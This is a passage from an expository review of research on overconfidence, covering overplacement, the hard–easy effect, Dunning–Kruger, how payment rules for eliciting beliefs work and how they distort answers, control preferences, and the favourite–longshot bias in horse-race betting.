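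One limit of these results is that some participants may have bet on themselves because they liked controlling the outcome or wanted to look confident. Acting on such motives would have cost them little in the second experiment, where a student who overstated her chance by 30 percentage points lost less than 54 cents on average. A similar error cost about $3 in the first, so the first experiment's evidence is more trustworthy on this point. In the journal version, Benoit, Dubra and Moore therefore claim only that no rational group of people "who care only about money" would have produced these answers.

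Participants may also have misjudged the quiz rather than themselves. Suppose 40% of a group correctly believe they have at least a 50% chance of being in the top 30% for logical ability, but the quiz is so badly designed that the scores are random. Only 30% of the confident people will finish in the top 30%, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that they overrated their logic.

Other suitable tests have given mixed results. Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True Overconfidence*, asked people how likely they thought they were to hold each possible rank on several abilities and tasks. They found considerable overplacement, both for groups as a whole and for individuals. Benoît and colleagues report that Burks and co-authors, who paid people for picking the fifth of the group they were most likely to be in, also found overplacement. Clark and Friesen did not find it, and neither did Moore and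 Healy when they averaged over quizzes of different difficulty. Benoît and colleagues consider it an open question how common and how large overplacement is.

### Why the difficulty of the task matters

Moore and Healy explain this mixed evidence by proposing that people know something about their own performance but less about everyone else's. They write a quiz taker's score as X = S + L. S is the average score on the quiz, which is high when the quiz is easy. L is how far her skill or luck puts her above or below that average. When she finishes, she has a feeling about her score, Y = X + E, where E is the error in the feeling. She observes only Y and has to work out the rest.

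Suppose someone taking a quiz expects to score 5 out of 10 and expects the same of everyone else. Afterward, she feels that she scored 9. The four extra points could come from an easy quiz, her own skill or luck, or an error in her impression. How much she should attribute to each depends on how much each tends to vary. Let the variances, a standard measure of spread, be 4 for the ease of the quiz, 2 for skill or luck, and 2 for error. With normal (bell-shaped) distributions, Bayes' rule divides the four points in proportion to these variances, so she should attribute two to the quiz, one to her skill or luck, and one to error.

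Her best guess of her own score includes the points for the quiz and for herself, which gives 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. Her best guess of another person's score includes only the points for the quiz, which gives 5 + 2 = 7. In symbols, with m for the score she expected, y for the score she feels she got and v for each variance:

Own score = m + (y − m) · (v_S + v_L) / (v_S + v_L + v_E) = 5 + 4 · 6/8 = 8

Others' scores = m + (y − m) · v_S / (v_S + v_L + v_E) = 5 + 4 · 4/8 = 7

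These weights follow from Moore and Healy's model, but their printed formula for a person's own score uses the weight for other people's scores instead. With that formula, she would guess 7 for herself as well.

Now suppose the quiz really was easy and the average score was 9. If people's feelings are right on average, the average student guesses 8 for herself and 7 for others. She underestimates her own score by one point, and she overplaces herself by one point because on average nobody is ahead. If the quiz was hard and the average score was 1, the same reasoning gives guesses of 2 for herself and 3 for others, so she overestimates her score and underplaces herself. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones the hard–easy effect. In the model, everyone reasons correctly, and the errors cancel out over many quizzes. But a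 researcher who sets only easy quizzes will see overplacement and no underplacement.

The same reasoning explains some odd findings outside the laboratory. Smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer but believe they run less risk than other smokers. If people start with too high an estimate of a small risk, and know more about their own habits than other people's, they will lower their estimate more for themselves than for others. Similarly, new drivers, who find driving hard, tend to think they are worse than average.

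Moore and Healy tested the theory on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon, who each took 18 trivia quizzes with ten questions. A third of the quizzes were easy, a third medium and a third hard. Before and after each quiz, the students gave a probability for every score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. The researchers paid them for their rank and for the accuracy of their forecasts. The table shows the average results for forecasts made after the quiz but before the students learned their scores:

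| Quiz | Actual score | Own estimate | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

The errors go in the directions the theory predicts. Before the quizzes, the students expected an average score of 5.36 both for themselves and for the other participant, so they did not start out believing they were better than others. After a quiz, they moved their estimates of their own scores by 3.43 points on average and their estimates of the other person's by only 2.63, as the theory predicts for people who know more about themselves. The theory also implies that estimates should switch from too high to too low at about the score people expected in advance, but a line fitted to the students' answers crosses the true scores at around 7. Moore and Healy suggest that people judge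 their performance more accurately on easy questions than on hard ones.

The theory makes Benoît and colleagues' results harder to interpret, because both of their experiments used easy quizzes. A person who finds the sample questions simple may give her own ability too much credit. Half the participants in the first experiment saw how earlier test takers had scored, which should have corrected this mistake, but they bet the same way as the others. This is some evidence that the overplacement did not come only from misjudging how hard the quiz was.

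Moore and Healy's theory does not explain overprecision, which they also found. From each forecast, they took the range of scores to which the student gave a probability of about 90%. The true score fell inside that range 73% of the time. The figure was 55% for forecasts made before the quiz and about 85% for those made afterwards, so students were still too confident after taking it. Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty and in every round, even though by the later rounds the students had seen both very easy and very hard quizzes and had good reason to give wider ranges.

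Inferring irrationality from such figures also needs care. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2021) considers people who are right about only 60% of the opinions they hold with 80% confidence. He points out that we can't conclude they are irrational without an account of how being rational relates to being right, which earlier studies had not provided. For instance, a researcher who picks misleading questions can make well-reasoned answers look overconfident.

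### Are the least skilled the most overconfident?

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who scored low on tests of various skills ranked themselves too high, while those in the top quarter ranked themselves too low. They concluded that unskilled people don't know they are unskilled. Later researchers named the pattern the Dunning–Kruger effect.

Luck alone can produce a strong Dunning–Kruger pattern. Suppose that 100 equally good students would each average 70 marks over many exams, and that each predicts 70 for the next one. Half are unlucky and score 60, and the other half are lucky and score 80. The low scorers have overestimated their mark by ten and the high scorers have underestimated theirs by ten, even though all of them judged their skill correctly.

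To avoid this problem, a researcher needs a second measure of skill that the luck of the exam did not affect. Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2015), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, asked economics students to predict their exam grades and used their grade point averages as the second measure. They compared students only on the part of their exam performance that their grade point averages predicted, a method called instrumental variables. In the example of the 100 equal students, this method would find no relationship between skill and overconfidence. In the real data, less skilled students were still more overconfident, but the relationship was significantly weaker than in a simple comparison.

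The correction may even go too far. It assumes that luck in a student's earlier grades had no effect on her prediction, but a student who had been lucky before would probably expect a good mark again. Students with high averages would then look more overconfident than their skill alone would make them look, which would hide part of the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

Even if less skilled people do overestimate themselves more, they may not be reasoning badly. In Moore and Healy's model, people who are unsure how well they did shift their estimates toward what they expected beforehand. The weakest therefore guess too high and the strongest too low, even if everyone reasons correctly. A better test is to group people by something they knew when they made their predictions, because rational beliefs should be right on average within each group.

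Benoît and colleagues' second experiment comes close to this, because the students took a five-question practice quiz before stating their chances. The 31 who got every practice question right put their chance of finishing in the top half at 71% on average, and 71% of them finished there. The 36 who got three or four right were almost as confident, at about 69%, even though they probably had some idea of how they had done on five easy questions. Only about 39% of them finished in the top half. The overplacement came almost entirely from these 36 students, so the finding depends on a small group at one university.

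## How are beliefs measured, and what can distort the answers?

The students in Benoît and colleagues' second experiment stated their chances under a payment rule, and they might have given different numbers under another rule or none. Economists use the term "elicitation" for asking people about their beliefs, with or without payment for accuracy. The elicitation method determines which forms of overconfidence a study can detect, and it can make someone with correct beliefs look overconfident.

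### Ratings, forecasts and ranges

Researchers can ask people to rate themselves, as Svenson did with his drivers. Asking people to compare themselves with others may reveal overplacement, and it works for skills that no short quiz can test. But people may apply different standards, and a rating doesn't show how sure they are. They can also rate themselves too high to seem capable, or too low to seem modest, without penalty.

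Paying for accuracy should help with that last problem. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, cite several experiments in which paid answers were better than unpaid ones. But *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of an online comparison by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon, reports that the payment rules with the best theoretical properties did not always produce better data than simply asking.

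A point forecast is a single number, such as how many quiz questions a person thinks she got right. Subtracting her real score gives her overestimation. Researchers often pay a bonus if the forecast is exactly right, which makes the most likely score the best answer, rather than the average one. Suppose a student gives herself a 40% chance of having scored 10, a 30% chance of 9 and a 30% chance of 5. Her average expected score is 8.2, but 10 gives her the best chance of the bonus. If students like her have correct probabilities and all answer 10, they will appear to overestimate their scores by 1.8 on average.

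To measure overprecision, researchers ask people for a range and a level of confidence. Alpert and Raiffa's students, whose 98% ranges so often missed the truth, answered such questions, as did the finance chiefs in a later study of stock-market forecasts. Counting how many ranges contain the truth is a crude test, because someone asked for ten 90% ranges can make nine absurdly wide and one absurdly narrow, and so score exactly 90% while revealing nothing about her beliefs. A payment rule can prevent this by charging for the width of each range and charging much more for a miss. For a 90% range, the right charge for a miss is 20 times the distance between the truth and the nearer end of the range.

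The most informative method is to ask people for a full distribution, a probability for every possible result. If they give one for themselves and one for somebody else, the researcher can check for all three forms of overconfidence. Moore and Healy did this and calculated 90% ranges from the answers. These ranges contained the true value more often than the ranges people state directly for factual questions. Some of the gap may come from the method, but people also know more about their own quiz scores than about general facts.

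Reporting a full probability distribution takes a lot of effort. Each of Moore and Healy's students had to fill in at least 792 probabilities over 18 quizzes. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, argue that when a researcher needs only one number, asking for it directly saves time and may reduce careless answers.

### How a payment rule can reward honesty

A scoring rule is a payment formula meant to make an honest report the best-paid one. The quadratic rule pays:

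1 + 2 × (probability put on the true outcome) − (sum of the squared probabilities)

Suppose Dana thinks she has an 80% chance of passing a test, and the formula gives her payment in dollars. If she reports 80%, she gets 1 + 1.6 − (0.64 + 0.04) = $1.92 if she passes and 1 + 0.4 − 0.68 = $0.72 if she fails. Given her belief, her average payment would be $1.68. It would be $1.60 if she reported 100% and $1.50 if she reported 50%. For any report r, the average is 1.68 − 2(r − 0.8)², which is highest when r is 0.8.

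This works only if Dana cares about the average payment alone. An honest report leaves her with 72 cents if she fails, while a report of 50% guarantees her $1.50. If she dislikes risk, she will accept a lower average payment to narrow the gap between what she gets if she succeeds and what she gets if she fails. If she values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less to her than the last, her best report is about 74%. Someone with the same tastes and a 20% chance of success would report about 26%. Risk aversion pulls reports toward one half, which hides overestimation among people who think they will probably succeed and exaggerates it among people who think they will probably fail.

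Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, proposed a way around the problem. The person can win only a fixed prize, and her report affects her chance of winning it. The rule has three steps:

1. She reports a probability r that an event will happen.
2. The researcher calculates her squared error, which is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't.
3. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and she wins the prize if the number is larger than her squared error.

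Her chance of winning is therefore 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. With only one prize, there are no larger and smaller payments to trade off, so a person who wants the best chance of winning should be honest whatever her taste for risk. The table shows the chances when the event is that a computer has picked a red urn and not a blue one, and the true probability of red is 80%:

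| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Probability matching, which Benoît and colleagues used, also has a single prize. A student states her chance of finishing in the top half, and the computer draws a number between 0 and 100. If her stated chance is higher than the number, she wins $10 by finishing in the top half. Otherwise she gets a lottery ticket, and the number drawn is its percentage chance of winning $10. Suppose she believes her chance is 60% but states 90%. If the computer draws 75, she gets a bet on herself that she thinks has a 60% chance of winning, instead of a lottery with a 75% chance. If she understates her chance, she may get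 a lottery that is worse than the bet on herself.

Both rules reward honesty only weakly, because small errors cost very little. In the example, overstating by 30 points matters only when the computer's number falls between 60 and 90, which happens 30% of the time. When it does, the student's chance of winning is 15 points lower on average, so her expected loss is 0.3 × 0.15 × $10, or 45 cents. Benoît and colleagues' limit of 54 cents is a little higher because students in their experiment could choose only even numbers. Under the binarized rule with an $8 prize, a report that is 10 points off costs 8 cents on average.

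Benoît and colleagues checked whether the most confident students meant what they had said. Fifteen had put their chance of finishing in the top half at 86% or more. The researchers let them choose between losing $1 if they finished outside the top half and taking a 20% chance of losing $1. Thirteen chose to rely on their own rank, as their stated beliefs implied they should. Careless answers are therefore an unlikely explanation for their stated confidence, but a student who enjoyed relying on herself would have made the same choice.

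### When people see the payment rule

Danz and colleagues tested the binarized rule on a question with a known answer. They showed undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn and told them the chance that the red urn was selected, such as eight in ten. They then asked the students to report that chance, and told everyone that an accurate answer gave the best chance of winning the $8 prize.

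One group saw how each possible answer would affect their chances of winning, as in the table above, and 41.5% of their answers were wrong. In a group that did not see these figures, 21.7% were wrong. The difference was larger when the correct answer was not 50%, at 52.8% against 20.3%. Of the informed group's wrong answers, 54% lay between the correct answer and 50%, and 33% were too extreme.

Risk aversion does not explain these errors, since participants' measured taste for risk did not predict them. Some participants were hedging. Reporting 50% gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was, and some said afterwards that they liked that. Others probably found it hard to combine the two chances. When Danz and colleagues gave a third group a calculator that combined them, the pull toward the middle disappeared, though 32.5% of the answers were still wrong. *Replication Report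 of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull toward the middle, but it reanalyses the original data, so it checks the calculations without adding new evidence.

This distortion can change what a study concludes about overconfidence. In 2007 Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found that men entered tournaments more often than women, partly because the men were more overconfident about their rank. Danz and colleagues repeated the study using the binarized rule. They found the same result when participants did not see the chances of winning under this rule. When participants saw those chances, men still competed more but no longer appeared more confident than women, and confidence did not help explain who competed.

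In practice, researchers should tell participants that honest answers pay best, without explaining the payment formula. They can say this truthfully only if it holds for the whole experiment, including the task the belief is about.

### Paying for a belief without changing the behaviour

Pęski and Stewart show how paying people for their stated beliefs can give them a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose a student thinks two answers to a multiple-choice question are equally likely and knows that a third is wrong. A right answer earns $2. She also states the chance that her answer is right, which can win her an $8 prize under the binarized rule. If she picks a plausible answer and reports 50%, she expects $1 for the answer and $6 from the prize. If she picks the answer she knows is wrong and reports 0%, she wins the full $8. The researcher would then record her as having accurate beliefs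 and little knowledge.

Probability matching removes this temptation, because the student earns more on average when her answer is more likely to be right. With the same $8 prize, an honest report of 50% earns $5 on average and an honest report of 0% earns $4.

Pęski and Stewart prove which questions a researcher can pay for without changing the original choice. In their notation, the question is about a quantity X that depends on the person's action a and the true state of the world θ. It is always safe if:

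X(a; θ) = u(a; θ) + d(θ)

Here u is what the task pays and d is any amount that the person's action cannot change. She can raise the expected value of X only by doing better at the task, so the two payments reward the same action. A researcher can therefore safely ask for a person's expected score on a test that pays for each right answer. But it is not safe to pay her for reporting the chance that her score is above some cutoff, because the answers that make this most likely may not give the highest expected score.

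Many experiments on overconfidence use questions that fail this condition, such as asking participants how likely they are to score above the median. Pęski and Stewart conclude that in most of these cases no payment rule could avoid the distortion. Their result concerns what someone who calculated carefully could gain by failing on purpose. It does not show that participants in those experiments did so, and few people would work out this strategy in the middle of a quiz.

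### Bets on oneself against a lottery

Instead of asking for numbers, researchers can let people bet on their own rank, as Benoît and colleagues did in the first of their quiz experiments. But people may like such a bet for reasons other than their chance of winning, so this is the main case in which researchers can mistake a preference for a belief.

Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini introduced an influential version in 2005, which Protte (2025) describes in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*. Groups of participants voted on whether a bonus would go to the half of the group with the best scores on a vocabulary test or to each person who rolled a 4, 5 or 6 on a die. Participants saw two sample questions before voting, and the majority's choice applied to everyone. The researchers varied the difficulty of the test and whether the bonus was real or hypothetical.

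Most participants voted for the test in three of the four conditions, but only 39% did when the test was hard and the bonus was real. Hoelzl and Rustichini inferred that people underplace themselves on hard tasks when money is at stake. Another possible reason for avoiding the test is ambiguity aversion, the common dislike of betting on unknown odds. The die gave exactly a 50% chance of winning, but nobody knew how good the others were.

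Protte repeated the hard test with a real bonus, using German speakers online. He suspected that some people had voted for the die out of concern for others, since more than half of the group could win by luck. He therefore compared a lottery like the original with one that always had exactly 50 winners out of 100. The change made no difference, with the test winning 74.4% of the votes against the first lottery and 71.7% against the second. Neither vote reproduced the original result.

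The two studies may disagree because the tests were not equally hard. Protte replaced the old vocabulary test with timed word analogies because people can now look up words online. His participants got 12.8 of 20 questions right on average, compared with about 7 on the original hard test. Moore and Healy's theory predicts overplacement on easier tasks and underplacement on harder ones, so both results could be correct.

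Protte also asked people to predict scores and explain their votes, and the answers show that a vote may not reflect what the voter believes about their own performance. Of the participants who expected to beat the group's average, 87% voted for the test, but so did 41% of those who did not. Among those who voted for the test, 17% said they wanted the bonus to depend on themselves and not on luck, and 26% said that rewarding merit was right. One of them did not expect to win the bonus. Among those who voted for the lottery, 22% wanted everyone to have an equal chance. These explanations are only what people chose to write, but a researcher who counted only votes would have recorded all of these people as confident or unconfident.

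### The price of control

A control preference is a desire for an outcome to depend on oneself, separate from any effect on the chance of winning. It is a taste, whereas the illusion of control is a mistake. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) separated this preference from beliefs by measuring the beliefs first.

An earlier draft of their study, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes the procedure. Students at the University of Delaware each had a ten-question quiz and an anonymous partner with a different quiz. Each student looked at every question in both quizzes for 15 seconds, then stated the chance that she would answer each of her own questions correctly and that her partner would answer each of his. Next she made ten choices between winning $20 if she answered a particular question correctly and winning $20 if her partner answered one of his. For each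 choice, the screen showed only the two probabilities she had stated, so the researchers could tell when she chose the option she thought less likely to pay.

Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of the choices, but would have done so in only 56.4% if they had acted solely on their stated beliefs. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of her expected earnings to rely on herself, though participants differed widely. In the draft, over 80% behaved as if they had a fixed price for control, most commonly zero. More than a quarter would pay something for control, and a few preferred to rely on their partner.

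Ambiguity aversion could also produce this pattern, because people know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's. The researchers therefore told some participants how confident their partner was, how he had scored on an earlier quiz and how many previous participants had answered the question correctly. This barely changed the price people paid for control. Similarly, Protte found that ambiguity aversion was about the same among those who voted for the test and those who voted for the lottery, though he measured it with hypothetical choices.

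Owens and colleagues may have underestimated the preference for control. They measured beliefs with probability matching, which also asks people to choose between relying on themselves and a random draw. People who like control would overstate their chances of answering their own questions correctly, and the researchers would then count part of that preference as belief.

Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More than Money Matters*, measured how much the desire for control distorts reported beliefs, using a new method that reduces its influence. They found that people using ordinary probability matching report beliefs 18% higher than their true ones in order to gain control. Aims other than money accounted for 68% of what researchers would normally measure as overconfidence.

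That finding matters for the 74 students in the earlier quiz experiment, who put their chance of finishing in the top half at 67.2% on average. If their reports were also 18% too high, their true average belief was about 57%, much closer to the correct 50%. This correction is rough because the two experiments had different participants. Applying it equally to everyone would also be wrong, because Benoît and colleagues cite evidence that more confident people lean further toward betting on themselves.

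Attitudes to ambiguity need a separate correction, and in 2024 Mohammed Abdellaoui, Han Bleichrodt and Cédric Gutierrez proposed a way to separate them from beliefs. Asking about both sides of a bet shows the basic idea. Suppose Dana values a bet on finishing in the top half as highly as a lottery with a 60% chance of winning, and a bet on finishing in the bottom half as highly as one with a 50% chance. The two figures add up to 110%, so they can't both be her beliefs. If her liking for uncertain bets raises each figure equally, her real beliefs are 55% and 45%. Someone who dislikes ambiguity would give figures that add up to less than 100%, and a single bet on herself would make her look less confident than she is. The method is limited when people bet on their own performance, because control may add more to the bet on doing well, and anyone betting on doing badly can win by not trying.

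### Does measured overconfidence predict choices?

Measures of overconfidence are useful to economists only if they help predict what people do. Gill and Qiao (2026) tested this in *Choosing Complexity* with 307 students at Purdue University. The students took an 11-question test of abstract reasoning and then guessed their scores, with a $2 bonus for an exact guess. The researchers defined overconfidence as the guess minus the score. The errors were spread fairly evenly around zero, so the students as a group were not notably overconfident.

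Each student then chose twice between a simpler and a more complex task. Each task was to type 20 letters according to a rule, without a mistake, in 60 seconds. In one pair, success paid $6.50 at the simpler task and $11 at the more complex one, while failure at either paid $1. A student earned more on average from the complex task if her chance of completing it was more than 55% of her chance of completing the simpler one.

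Among students with the same test score, those who guessed a higher score chose the complex task more often. Guessing two points too high rather than two points too low was associated with a 21-percentage-point higher chance of choosing it. The students chose the task with the higher expected payoff in about 75% of cases, and a task that was too complex for them in the rest. Nobody attempted both tasks in a pair, so this classification depends on a statistical model of how each student would have done at the task she turned down.

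The result shows that the measure predicts choices, but it is weaker evidence that wrong beliefs caused those choices. Among students with the same test scores, those who counted as more overconfident were more likely to succeed at their tasks, and in one of the two pairs they also earned more. Confidence may have helped them concentrate, or, as Gill and Qiao suggest, some of them may have had abilities that the reasoning test did not capture. A capable student who did badly on 11 questions would look overconfident but would be right to choose the harder task. Overconfidence had no statistically clear link with choosing the wrong task. A second ability test would help show which students had overrated themselves and which had been unlucky on the first.

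## When does a choice reveal a wrong belief and not an unusual preference?

A student who picks a task that is too hard for her may overestimate her ability, or she may like a challenge. Researchers usually cannot tell a wrong belief from an unusual preference by observing choices alone. Economists call this an identification problem, because more observations of the same kind would not solve it. Other evidence or stronger assumptions can help, though either can fail.

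### Why choices alone are not enough

In the standard model described earlier, the value of an action x is:

V(x) = Σ p(s) · u(x | s)

Now suppose a second person holds a different belief p̃(s), which gives every state some chance, and has this utility:

ũ(x | s) = [p(s) / p̃(s)] · u(x | s)

In every state, the second person's belief times her utility equals p(s) · u(x | s), the same as for the first person, so they value every action equally and make the same choices from any menu.

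Decision theorists have known this result for decades, and Tsakas (2025) sets it out in *Belief identification by proxy*. Economists mostly avoid the problem by assuming that money is worth the same to a person in every state. Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability relies on that assumption, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but he was willing to accept it because he had no better solution.

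Tsakas's main example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he is well, she must think his chance is 82%.

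A simpler case shows how many explanations can fit one decision. A venture costs $1 and returns $3 if it succeeds, and its true chance of success is 30%. It returns 90 cents on average, so someone who knows the odds and cares only about the average return would decline. Three people accept:

- Eva cares only about the average return but believes the chance is 35%. Any belief above one third would lead her to accept.
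- Frank knows the chance is 30% but likes risk. His utility from ending up with x dollars is x to the power 1.1, so the venture is worth 0.3 × 3^1.1, or about 1.005, and keeping his dollar is worth 1.
- Gita knows the chance is 30% and has no taste for risk, but she enjoys running the venture. If the enjoyment is worth 10 cents to her, it just makes up for the expected loss.

Further offers can tell these three apart:

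| Offer | Eva | Frank | Gita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 for the venture, which may return $3 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Pay $2 for a venture twice the size | Accepts | Accepts | Declines |
| Pay $1 for a coin flip that may return $1.90 | Declines | Accepts | Declines |

This works only if Gita's enjoyment does not grow with the size of the venture and Frank likes risk in coin flips as much as in business. Even then, offers of money that depend on the venture can't distinguish Eva from a fourth person, Hana. Hana knows the chance of success is 30%, but she values a dollar about 1.26 times as much if the venture succeeds, perhaps because success would open up other projects to spend it on.

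As with Ana and Clara, the difference matters for choosing a remedy, since only Eva would change her mind if she learned the odds. It does not matter for predicting whether people will accept more offers like these.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

A researcher who knows what people forecast can compare the forecasts with what happened. If people report honestly, the comparison requires no assumption about their tastes. But the outcomes must be at least partly independent, and in ordinary life they often are not.

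Suppose that 1,000 founders each put their chance of success at 50%. New firms succeed 60% of the time in an ordinary year and 20% of the time in a recession, and one year in four is a recession, so the founders are right on average. A researcher who treats the firms as 1,000 independent trials will expect a success rate within about three points of 50%. If she happens to study a recession year, she will find only about 200 successes and conclude that the founders were far too optimistic. In an ordinary year she would find about 600 and conclude that they were too pessimistic.

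Studying more founders would not help, because the same recession hits all of them. With these numbers, if recessions occur independently each year, she would need about twelve years of data before an error of ten percentage points equaled two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

A researcher with data from a single recession year can still learn something by comparing founders with one another. If founders who gave themselves a 70% chance of success succeed no more often than those who said 30%, the recession does not easily explain the result, unless it hit the confident founders' industries harder. This comparison tests whether founders can tell good prospects from bad ones, but not whether their forecasts were too high on average.

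Finding an error also doesn't show that it changed a decision. Someone who puts the $3 venture's chance of success at 32% is too optimistic, but 32% is still below one third, so if she accepts, optimism alone can't be the reason.

### Adding stated beliefs to choices

Manski argues for combining choices with beliefs that people report as probabilities. He illustrates the need with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the offer or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, who differ in what they want and in how they expect the other player to respond. With $12 to split, the offers are:

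| Proposer's aim | Expects the chance of acceptance to rise from 50% at $0 to 100% at $6 | Expects it to rise from 0% at $0 to 100% at $6 | Expects it to rise from 0% at $0 to 100% at $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most money for herself | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| Cares equally about both payoffs | $6 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six offer half, and two of those four are selfish. If the experimenter asked proposers what they expected, she could tell selfish from fair-minded people in the first and third columns, but not in the middle column, where both kinds offer $6.

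The same approach works on larger decisions. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) reviews studies that put survey answers into models of saving and work. A worker who saves a lot may be patient, or may expect the government to cut Social Security, the American public pension. Without data on the worker's expectations, researchers need stronger assumptions to tell these explanations apart. Respondents to the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey, report how much Social Security they expect to receive and how likely they think they are to live to 75. But Koşar and O'Dea point out that unless researchers also model how people form their expectations, they have to assume that those expectations would stay the same under a new policy.

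Paying people for accurate reports does not remove the problem of state-dependent utility, because a paid report is a kind of bet. Suppose the woman in Tsakas's example believes her husband has a 50% chance of recovering and values money twice as much if he does. Under the quadratic scoring rule, she does best to report 67%. Most other payment rules have the same weakness, so these methods work best for measuring beliefs about events in which people have no stake.

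Tsakas's solution is to ask about something else. Suppose the husband has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug in a trial and otherwise gets a placebo. The wife doesn't care which he received once she knows whether he has recovered. So she has no reason to distort her answers to two questions: how likely is it that he had the drug if he recovers, and how likely is it if he stays paralysed? Suppose she says 80% and 40%. Let q be her overall chance of his recovery. Since she knows that the chance of the drug is 50%,

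0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.5, so q = 0.25

She therefore believes there is a 5% chance (0.25 × 0.2) that he gets the placebo and recovers. He has a 50% chance of getting the placebo, so she believes his chance of recovering without the drug is 10% (0.05 / 0.5).

The calculation assumes that she accepts the 50% figure and believes the placebo does nothing. It is also sensitive to small errors. If she had said 75% instead of 80%, the answer would have been about 14%.

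Researchers can also use surveys to account for tastes. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) proposes asking people how likely they would be to choose various options in imagined situations, then comparing the real choices of people who gave similar answers. This can work even if the answers don't match what people would really do, as long as the same hidden traits drive both the answers and the choices. But those traits could be beliefs or tastes, and the method alone does not distinguish between them.

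### Holding preferences fixed

An experimenter can offer two bets with the same prizes, so that the taste for money cannot explain a preference for one over the other. The entry game in DellaVigna's survey uses this design to compare contests that reward skill with contests that reward luck. This rules out only tastes that apply equally to both bets. Someone with a control preference, who likes an outcome to depend on herself, would still lean toward the contest of skill.

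Another approach is to change the odds and leave the payoffs alone. Drèze gives the example of a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. He may cross safely, suffer minor damage or lose his mast. Taking on a crew would make losing the mast less likely, and waiting for tomorrow's forecast would change the chance of meeting the storm, but neither would change how much he would mind losing the mast. An analyst who sees how his choices among bets respond to both changes can work out his beliefs and his utilities separately. One change alone would not be enough, because there are three possible outcomes. Drèze accepts that few real situations offer enough variation.

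Information treatments test for wrong beliefs in ordinary decisions by telling a randomly chosen group the true odds and leaving the others uninformed. A difference in behavior suggests that the informed group had held wrong beliefs, but the message may also have made them think about a risk they knew about and had been ignoring, or led them to guess what the researcher wanted.

Suppose 40 out of 100 people drop a business plan after reading that 30% of such firms succeed. In another group of 100, 25 drop it after reading only a reminder to consider the chance of failure. About 15 of the 40 therefore dropped the plan because of the figure itself. Researchers should also ask both groups for their beliefs before and after the message. If people's choices change but their beliefs do not, attention is a better explanation than a wrong belief. If neither changes, people may have already known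 the odds, or they may think the odds do not apply to them.

### Racetrack bettors: love of risk or misjudged odds?

Bettors on horse races lose a much larger share of their stakes on outsiders than on favourites, a pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, studied 6.4 million horse starts in American races between 1992 and 2001. Betting on the favourite in every race would have lost 5.5% of the money staked, betting at random 23%, and betting on horses with odds of 100/1 or longer about 61%.

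Bettors might know the odds and enjoy risk, as Frank does, or they might overrate the chances of outsiders, as Eva does. Let O be the odds, so that a winning $1 bet at 9/1 returns $10 including the stake, and let p be the horse's true chance of winning. The explanations based on risk and on misjudged odds are, respectively:

U(O) = 1 / p

π(p) = 1 / (O + 1)

U(O) is the utility of winning at odds O, on a scale where losing the bet is 0 and not betting is 1. π(p) is the chance bettors act on when the true chance is p. Suppose horses at 9/1 win 8% of the time. Bettors may treat 8% as 10%, or they may know it is 8% and value the win at 12.5, while a risk-neutral bettor would value it at 10. A researcher can choose either U or π to fit every price, so bets on the winner cannot separate the two explanations.

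Snowberg and Wolfers therefore looked at bets on combinations of horses. An exacta pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. If bettors misjudge odds, they act as if horse A, at 4/1, has a 1 in 5 chance of winning and horse B, at 9/1, has a 1 in 10 chance. If A wins, B and the other horses share the remaining 80%, so B's chance of coming second is 0.1 / 0.8, or 1 in 8. The exacta then has a perceived chance of 1/5 × 1/8, or 1 in 40, which implies odds of 39/1, the average in the data for such a pair. For B first and A second, the same method gives 44/1, which also matches the data.

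A love of risk predicts different prices. An exacta at 39/1 is as risky as a bet on a 39/1 outsider, and bettors should overpay for it just as much. Snowberg and Wolfers calculated prices under both theories and compared them with the real ones. They did the same for quinellas, which pay if the two named horses come first and second in either order, and for trifectas, which require the first three in order:

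| Bet | Races | Average error, love of risk | Average error, misjudged odds | Share of races where misjudged odds came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
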